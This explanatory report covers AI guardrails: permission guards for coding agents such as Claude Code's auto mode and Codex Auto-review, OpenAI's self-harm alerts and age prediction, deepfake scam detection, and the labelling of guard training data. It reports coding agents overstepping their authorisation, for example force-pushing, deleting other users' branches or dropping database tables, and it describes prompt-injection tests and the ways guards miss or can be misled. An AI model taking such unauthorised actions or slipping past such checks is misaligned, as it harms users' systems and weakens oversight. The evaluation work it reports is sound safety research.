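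The 17% is the most important of these figures and also the least certain. It represents 9 misses in a small set of cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overeager action too subtle for anyone to notice. And Anthropic used the same set to tune the fast check and compare designs for the guard, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

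Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the guard had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (*pull request*, a set of changes that a programmer submits for review). The guard treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

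### 1,053 testers against the guard

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on how many people do read every request carefully. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

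The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The gap is too wide for small flaws in the study to explain, but the set-up probably made it wider than it would be in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which would narrow the gap.

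The choice of commands may also have favoured the guard. Anthropic describes them only as clearly dangerous. A guard that compares each action with the user's request should fairly easily stop a destructive command that nobody asked for. It has more trouble when an overeager agent does something close to what the user wanted, as the earlier 17% figure suggests.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that auto mode did well simply by blocking a lot, but that figure comes from an earlier version and from other people's work. Anthropic was also studying its own product, a week before making it the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

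Tiredness may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Even if tiredness explains the whole fall, it explains little of the gap between people and the guard, because people stopped only 17% of the planted commands when they were fresh. Even near the beginning, most testers either did not read the request or did not recognise the danger.

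### A setting where people did better

People did far better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

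Participants who had to approve every action stopped an average of 59.6% of the seven actions. Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain this. There were only 18 requests, and each described the action in plain language with the amount or recipient. Supervising the assistant was also the participants' only task. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want a lounge pass. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

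A second group saw only the 10 actions that a language model had flagged: all seven that went too far and three that the task required. Participants stopped only 53.9% of the seven, which is no better than when people were asked about every action. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three that the task required. Passing flagged actions to a person therefore protects the user only when that person decides correctly.

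Yan also let 35 participants write rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of such actions, the worst result of the three groups.

### What happened in real sessions

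Experiments with invented tasks can't show how much harm occurs in practice, so Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

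This is the only comparison that involves real damage to real projects, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. An engineer quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, turns auto mode off when he works on production systems because mistakes there are so damaging. If many people do this, the sessions with manual approval include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, which makes auto mode look safer by comparison. Session length biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since auto mode became the default. A session with more work in it has more opportunities for harm, which makes the lower figure for auto mode more impressive.

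The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode, which Anthropic does not report. If, hypothetically, both modes had the same number of sessions and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the reported rates would give 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. The finding agrees with the experiment on testers, but it does not show on its own that the guard prevents more harm than people do.

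### Harder cases and outside tests

Anthropic also had outside firms test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the guard, its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The guard also improved on the attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Some of the overall gain could have come from fixing the attacks that Apollo had shared.

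Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each one ten times per model. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode. This is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but we can't learn much about the guard from it, because only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average even with permission checks switched off.

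The first independent evaluation gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026 on AmPermBench, a test they built with 128 requests of four kinds: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

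These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two studies tested different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues wrote ambiguous requests and placed things the user was allowed to change right next to things the user wasn't. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when there are two jobs, job-dev-4812-a and job-dev-4812-s, and only one is the user's to cancel, so the right and wrong commands differ by a single letter. In ordinary work, most actions are nowhere near the limit of what the user may change, and the planted commands in Anthropic's August study were far beyond it. Ji and colleagues say that the 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

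The false alarms have a similar explanation. More than half came when the agent tried to restart services, often live ones that the user was entitled to restart. Restarting a live service looks risky no matter who asks for it. The agent also tended to retry blocked restarts one by one, and each retry counted as another false alarm.

AmPermBench includes a version of this section's running example, the deletion of shared branches after a vague request, which Anthropic lists as something auto mode should block. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent attempted 22 unauthorised deletions and auto mode stopped 5. Some of the branches had similar names but belonged to different users, so the guard needed information about who owned them. A user who read the command properly might well have known, though AmPermBench did not test people.

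Ji and colleagues also found that the agent finished the task without touching anything it shouldn't 29.7% of the time with no permission checks and 32.8% of the time in auto mode, so the guard made little difference on these cases. The test was limited because the computer systems were simulated, each request ran only once, and a language model did the grading, though it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions that both judged. Anthropic has since given the guard more information, such as whether a code repository is public and, before commands that could discard unsaved work, the repository's state. That might help with some of these cases.

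A command can also match the request exactly and still do something the user didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such tasks that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote a file of source code. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. A person reading those commands would have had the same problem as the guard. The paper's own system, CAPER, runs each command in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can't do lasting damage, and gives the approver a short report on what the command does to the files. CAPER blocked both commands, and the agent used the reasons it gave to find a safe way of finishing each task. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that CAPER allowed, which seems a short delay for seeing what a command does.

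### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also uses a sandbox, but to limit what the agent can do on its own. By default, Codex can read files, edit within permitted folders and run local commands, but it can't access the internet. Ordinary software enforces these limits without judging what the agent's actions mean. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, Codex must ask for approval to go beyond them. When Auto-review is on, the request goes to a second AI agent instead of the user.

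In the branch example, Codex could inspect the project without involving this reviewer. Deleting branches on a shared server needs a network connection, so Codex would have to request approval. The reviewer would then see the proposed command, the user's messages, what Codex has told the user, and relevant earlier actions with their results, but not Codex's private reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's guard about which branches exist and who made them, but it is also more exposed to planted instructions and to Codex's own account of events.

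When the reviewer denies an action, it gives reasons, and Codex must find a substantially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Codex stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex, the agent, found a safer way in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

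Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to estimate what the reviewer misses, because truly dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Across all prompt-injection categories, including others such as deleting data, it denied 90.2%, though the researchers say most of the additional misses were not very serious. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions can't be ranked against Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure comes from real cases.

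Trajectory Labs included Codex in its tests for Anthropic. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. That is worse than Claude's result, but the reduction is better evidence of a guard's value, because enough attacks succeeded without the guard to show whether it helped. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

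The sandbox greatly reduces the number of decisions that depend on a fallible guard. But the reviewer checks an action only when Codex asks to go outside the sandbox, so anything harmful that Codex can do inside the permitted folders goes ahead without review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantees, that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

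### Work that people still check

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans on August 14, 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that it is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Some customers already divide the work this way. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all the code he writes but approves each comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work. At the software company Gusto, the engineer who turns auto mode off for production systems weighs the time he would save against how bad a mistake could be, since "you're still responsible for what happens".

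Such a division makes sense on the evidence so far. The guard clearly did better than people who approved requests as a matter of routine, but no test has compared it with an expert paying attention to an important change. People don't always pay close attention to important work, however. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were more careful than others about approving destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

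## How do guardrails protect members of the public from harm by AI?

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the guardrail has to recognise the danger, change the chatbot's answer and sometimes bring in another person. Just stopping an action, which is how a guardrail on a coding agent protects files and servers, isn't enough. Other guardrails estimate whether a user is a child, or warn people about voices and videos that criminals have faked with AI. To run these guardrails, a company usually has to learn something private about the people it is trying to protect.

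### A conversation about suicide

OpenAI has described in several documents how it handles signs of harm in ChatGPT conversations. Suppose a man who mostly asks ChatGPT for recipes writes that his family will be better off after Friday, but never mentions suicide. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems look for signs of harm using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. OpenAI adds that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a concerning pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

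First, ChatGPT should refuse any request for methods, give the man the number of a local crisis line and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts. Most of this behaviour comes from training, but a guardrail can also switch the conversation to another model. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models.

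What happens next depends on whether he has named someone to contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated systems detect a serious concern, the procedure runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify his contact, and suggests ways for him to start that conversation himself.
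2. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, ideally in under an hour.
3. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and links to advice on how to talk about it. It doesn't include any of the chat.

For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent and teenager must first link their accounts, which turns alerts on by default. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI's head of youth and families says in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour of the prompt.

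OpenAI says much less about emergency services. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs the user to seek emergency help. OpenAI contacts the police itself when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to *other* people. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI said it was still working out when to call emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. The procedure on its current help page ends with the message to the parent.

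### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's own count, which Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) repeats. If the rate hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week. Reading one conversation from each person, at one minute per conversation, would keep about 450 reviewers busy every day.

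A "small team" can't do that, but it doesn't have to, because many of those users have presumably not named a contact or linked a parent, so a review couldn't lead to a message. Still, these numbers are why the steps need different thresholds. The threshold for showing a crisis line can be low, because showing it to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm, but the threshold for messaging a parent should be higher.

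OpenAI also tested the answers themselves, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that 91% of the new GPT-5 model's answers complied with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Mental health experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

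However, the experts reached the same verdict on an answer only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics OpenAI tested. A guard trained on such judgements can't be much more reliable than they are.

Long conversations are a known weak point for guardrails. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published a few weeks later, was much less encouraging about the products it covered, which were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Its testers posed as teenagers and got appropriate answers to short, clear prompts, but found that the guardrails weakened as conversations went on.

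### An outside test of the alerts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published a much larger test of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. In August, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. The testers had run their prompts on teenage accounts before the launch and ran them again afterwards.

Some protections worked, including the refusal of sexual role play, but the help for teenagers in crisis got worse on several measures. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. On those prompts, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. ChatGPT did encourage teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch, according to *ChatGPT's new teen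 mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from inside the institute that ran the test. Common Sense Media concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not have caused the decline.

The testers then tested what would trigger a parent alert. They created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

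The longer tests, in which testers sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks, produced only four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those topics. Later prompts on the same topics produced no more alerts.

OpenAI disputes the result. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it has since added this to a help page. It also told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). This could explain many of the missing alerts, but not all, because some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. The delay also means that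 a parent who links an account because they are worried about their child that evening might not get an alert in time.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts are unreliable. The new accounts were on the free tier, while the alerts came from paid accounts, so account type could also explain the difference. An outsider also can't tell whether the automated system missed the conversations or the human reviewers dismissed them, and these two problems would need quite different fixes.

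A test made up of crises also can't measure how often parents would receive needless alerts. Lowering the threshold would catch more crises but also send more needless alerts. As for the testers' independence, Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed. This California law takes effect in July 2027 and covers crisis referrals, parent alerts and age checks. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide.

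### A word that calls a person

In a much simpler example from the University of York's white paper on guardrails, a triage chatbot, which helps decide how urgently a patient needs care, hands the user to a person when a certain word appears. This doesn't depend on a classifier's estimate, so the designers can list the trigger words, test each one and know that the handover will happen every time.

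Like any word list, this trigger would miss the man who wrote about Friday and flag a patient who mentions that her uncle died by suicide years ago. In a triage service, that false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and may even be welcome, since the patient came for medical help and expects to talk to staff. In ChatGPT, the same trigger would flag students writing essays on *Hamlet*, and there would be no staff to take over the conversation.

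A word trigger is the better design where trained staff are already available, and such a service could add a classifier to catch hints that the trigger misses. A general chatbot needs the classifier from the start because it has to select the few cases that a person will see.

### Estimating a user's age

Teen protections only help if the company knows who is a teenager. Many children give a false date of birth, so OpenAI uses a second model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. None of these signals proves someone's age, because a teacher may also ask about homework every afternoon and many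 adults are active at the same hours as teenagers.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about a user's age or lacks information. This means using a low threshold, so a user might get the teen protections even if the model estimates only a 30% chance that the user is under 18.

When ChatGPT's age-detection feature mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses access to some content and must show a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, to get it back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from affected adults, some of whom saw the check as an invasion of privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticizes OpenAI for describing the selfie as a quick way to confirm age without plainly calling it biometric verification.

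A teenager the model misclassifies as an adult loses all the protections. If a parent had linked the account, the parental controls and alerts stop, though OpenAI tells the parent. This error seems clearly worse to me than making an adult take a selfie, which supports OpenAI's choice of a low threshold in principle.

The system appears to mistake many teenagers for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it had at times misclassified about 12% of minors this way. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people. The figure dates from before ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

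Common Sense Media's test suggests that ChatGPT still needs to improve at moving young users out of its adult version. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, testers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty, middle school and needing their parents to drive them, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

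A system that defaults to safety when unsure should surely react to a user who keeps repeating that they are 13, at least by turning on the protections until the user verifies their age. It does have reason to be slow to act on such statements, since a novelist may write in the voice of a 13-year-old, a mother may paste in her daughter's question, and a week-old account offers little history to judge.

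### Fake voices, fake videos and scam calls

In the cases above, the company checks its own chatbot, but people also need protection from AI that others use against them. A *deepfake* is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, and a *cloned voice* is a program's imitation of a person's voice, learned from a recording. Suppose a woman answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson saying he has crashed a car and needs money within the hour. A guardrail can examine how the voice sounds or what the caller is asking for.

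Developers train a classifier on genuine and artificial recordings to detect the traces that voice generators leave in the sound. A phone line compresses the sound and can remove some of these traces, and a new generator may leave traces that the classifier was not trained to detect. A detector that does very well on clean laboratory recordings can therefore do badly on a real call.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap using fakes that had circulated online in 2024. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. Losing half its score would make a nearly perfect detector no better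 than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

The fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date. The reason for the gap still applies, so a seller's accuracy figure is hard to rely on even when the seller reports it honestly, and some sellers have reported theirs dishonestly.

Judging what the caller wants avoids part of this problem. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones, which the company described in 2025, listens for conversation patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee urging the customer to move money at once. If it finds one, it warns the user during the call. It doesn't need to decide whether the voice is real, so it can also catch a human fraudster. A grandson who really has crashed a car may sound just as urgent, but a mistaken warning does little harm because his grandmother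 can still decide to help.

Where the check runs also matters. Google's runs on the phone, and the company says it neither stores the audio nor sends it to its servers. The feature is off until the user turns it on, and a beep lets the other person know it is active. A check on a server can use a larger model, and its operator can update it as soon as a new voice generator appears. But a company then receives the audio of a private call, including the voice of someone who may never have agreed to this. A server seems reasonable for a bank's customer line, where callers already expect recording, but the phone is the better place for checking family calls, even if the smaller model misses more.

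With either method, the absence of a warning doesn't prove that a call is genuine. The grandmother's best protection may still be to hang up and call her grandson on his usual number, which works however convincing the fake is.

### Who reads the conversation, and who finds out?

An on-device check can keep a conversation private because only the user needs the warning. Self-harm alerts can't work that way once another person has to step in. OpenAI's published procedures give the following picture:

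| Measure | Who assesses the case | Who finds out | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | Automated systems, then trained reviewers | The adult whom the user chose | Change or remove the contact at any time |
| Parent alert | Automated systems, then trained reviewers | The linked parent | Unlink the account, which OpenAI reports to the parent |
| Response to threats against others | Automated systems, then trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of serious cases | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible | Appeal against a ban |
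| Move to teen mode | An age-prediction model | The user | Verify their age if eligible, or email an objection |

OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Persona deletes a selfie or identity document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. These limits are sensible, but they start after the automated system has searched the conversation, and it has to search the conversations of people in no danger too. Some users may say less if they think a stranger could read it, and the chatbot can't offer a crisis line to a suicidal person who stays silent.

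Privacy defaults can also be hard to determine. The Indian Express, summarising Common Sense Media's report, reports that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, but OpenAI's help page lists the default as "off" for teenagers with a linked parent. Both could be true if training is on by default for teenagers without a linked parent, who also have no parent checking their settings.

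The ways to object work best for mistakes that OpenAI can reverse. It can restore an account or turn off teen mode, but it can't undo a message to a parent or a visit from the police. OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referral flexible because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon or a date. That makes sense, but it also makes it easier to mistakenly report someone who was venting or writing fiction. The opposite mistake, flagging a conversation and then doing nothing, has already led to lawsuits.

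Even a correct alert can do harm. In one Common Sense Media test, testers played Amara, a 14-year-old with a dead mother and an abusive father. The test counted the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in her position, a message to her father might have made things worse. Trusted Contact reduces this danger for adults by letting them choose who receives the message. But a teenager can link only one parent or guardian at a time, and that adult finds out if she unlinks them. For someone like Amara, the reviewer would need a third option, such as contacting a counsellor or a child-protection service.

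## What data teaches a guard to tell harmful from harmless?

A guard's policy may be a few pages long, while the guard can learn from more than a million labelled examples. Somebody therefore has to make many decisions that the policy doesn't settle, and the guard learns their mistakes.

### From a policy to a training set

Developers start by listing the harms that the guard should recognise, a list known as a *taxonomy*. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (Niknazar, Haley and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard for an education platform for schools. Its developers listed 100 unsafe topics, such as racist ideologies, 50 controversial or irrelevant ones, such as divorce, and 120 safe ones, such as the advantages of recycling. A taxonomy limits what a guard can learn, because developers usually gather examples one category at a time, and a harm that nobody listed may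 get no examples.

A category needs a definition as well as a name. "Divorce" covers a pupil's search for celebrity gossip and another pupil's question about why her father has moved out. The definition has to specify whether the guard should block each one, and the training set needs examples of both. Niknazar and colleagues collected 23,304 queries and at first assumed a label for each. They then reviewed the labels, found them imprecise, and reclassified the queries, 14,251 as appropriate and 9,053 as inappropriate.

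*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its guard for users' messages, describes much more detailed definitions than Llama Guard's 14 categories. Astroware divides 29 harmful areas into 2,416 subcategories, which cover both the harms and the legitimate uses closest to them. The entry for arson, for example, lists words that criminals and honest people both use, such as "accelerant", and legitimate purposes that a guard might mistake for the crime, such as fire investigation.

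A language model then writes the examples in pairs. In the harmful message, a user might ask which accelerant would burn down a rival's shop, and in the harmless one, how investigators detect an accelerant after a shop fire. A guard that relied on the word "accelerant" would get one of the two wrong, so training pushes it to rely on the user's purpose instead.

In Astroware's finished dataset, 35% of the examples are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular harm, and 17% are ordinary harmless messages. The ordinary messages matter because a guard trained mostly on harmful text tends to flag anything unfamiliar. Astroware held back 10,451 of its 1,259,451 examples for a final test, since testing a guard on its training examples would mostly measure how well it had memorized them.

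### How often do labellers agree?

Two people who label the same messages will agree on some of them by chance, especially if nearly all the messages are harmless. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (po − pe) ÷ (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

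Suppose two labellers read 1,000 messages and each marks 60 as harmful:

| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 10 | 50 |
| First labeller: harmless | 50 | 890 |

The two labellers agree on 900 of 1,000 messages, so po is 0.90. Each calls 6% of the messages harmful, so by chance they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The 90% looks good only because both labellers called the same 890 messages harmless. Of the 110 messages that at least one of them called harmful, they agreed on 10. If each had called half the messages harmful and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

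Real labels show a similar effect. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers social media content about American elections, people agreed on 91% of their judgements about hate speech and 68% of those about sensationalism. But average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32 for hate speech and 0.23 for sensationalism, so most of the difference between the two labels disappears after the correction.

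A low kappa shows that people disagree, but not why. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons in DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They built a simple model of each rater's habits and compared it with a model of the experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. Others disagreed with the experts where the policy was vague, for instance about whether a chatbot may simply change the subject after a harmful remark.

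Some disagreements between raters were related to age or education. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but those with less education considered the suggestion safe.

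Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Whose View of Safety?*, using 637 people and 1,000 AI-generated images. Overall agreement was 0.24 on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of finding an image more harmful to herself than a randomly chosen man did, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with white raters. The 0.24 probably understates how well people agree on ordinary images, because the study favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

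These differences are modest, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also found that harm ratings depend much more on the request than on the rater. The study asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. The requests' content explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% counting combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. People disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm, where a guard most needs reliable labels.

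A small difference between groups can still matter if a developer hires all its labellers from one group, because their errors will then tend in the same direction. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that, of the 450 images in the bias category, an all-South Asian, all-Latinx or all-Black panel would probably flag 24 to 28 that a panel of other people would pass.

Developers usually settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. This takes little effort, but it treats every disagreement as the same problem. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when labellers misread the instructions, a clearer policy when a rule is unclear, and a discussion of whose views should count when labellers hold different values. Developers can only do this if they keep the individual labels after the vote.

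Replacing human labelers with language models doesn't remove the uncertainty. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of them. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that how well models agreed with people depended more on how much the people disagreed among themselves than on their demographics. Models therefore have the most trouble with items that people disagree about, which are the ones where a developer would most like help.

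### Examples written by a language model

Harmful messages are rare in most products, so a developer can read a huge amount of traffic and find very few. In *OneShield*, DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested IBM's self-harm detector on material that volunteers had submitted to an open-source project. In a test set with roughly equal numbers of self-harm and other examples, 96% of the detector's flags were correct. On the volunteers' submissions, only 30–38% were correct, even though the rate of false alarms was lower. The detector missed no self-harm cases in the submissions, but the reported percentages would fit as few as three to eight genuine cases in each part of them, which is far too few to train a guard or to show that it rarely misses.

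*Synthetic data* can cover rare harms and languages that the labellers don't speak. A language model writes the examples from the policy, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *BARRED* (2026) needed only a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples. On four tasks, small guards trained on its data matched or beat much larger models. This makes a custom guard practical for a firm with no archive of harmful messages.

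*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns, however, that if a developer simply asks a model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflect that model's training instead of the developer's policy. Asked for questions that a school chatbot shouldn't answer, a general model would probably write about drugs and weapons, and might never mention divorce. Many of the results are also harmless despite being labeled harmful, and training on them makes a guard refuse too much, presumably because it learns to flag similar text.

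A generator may also refuse to write or translate something harmful, and its refusal can end up in the training set. Astroware found a refusal in Swahili stored as a harmless example, because its filter recognised refusals only in English. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) treats every synthetic example's label as weak until someone has cleaned the data.

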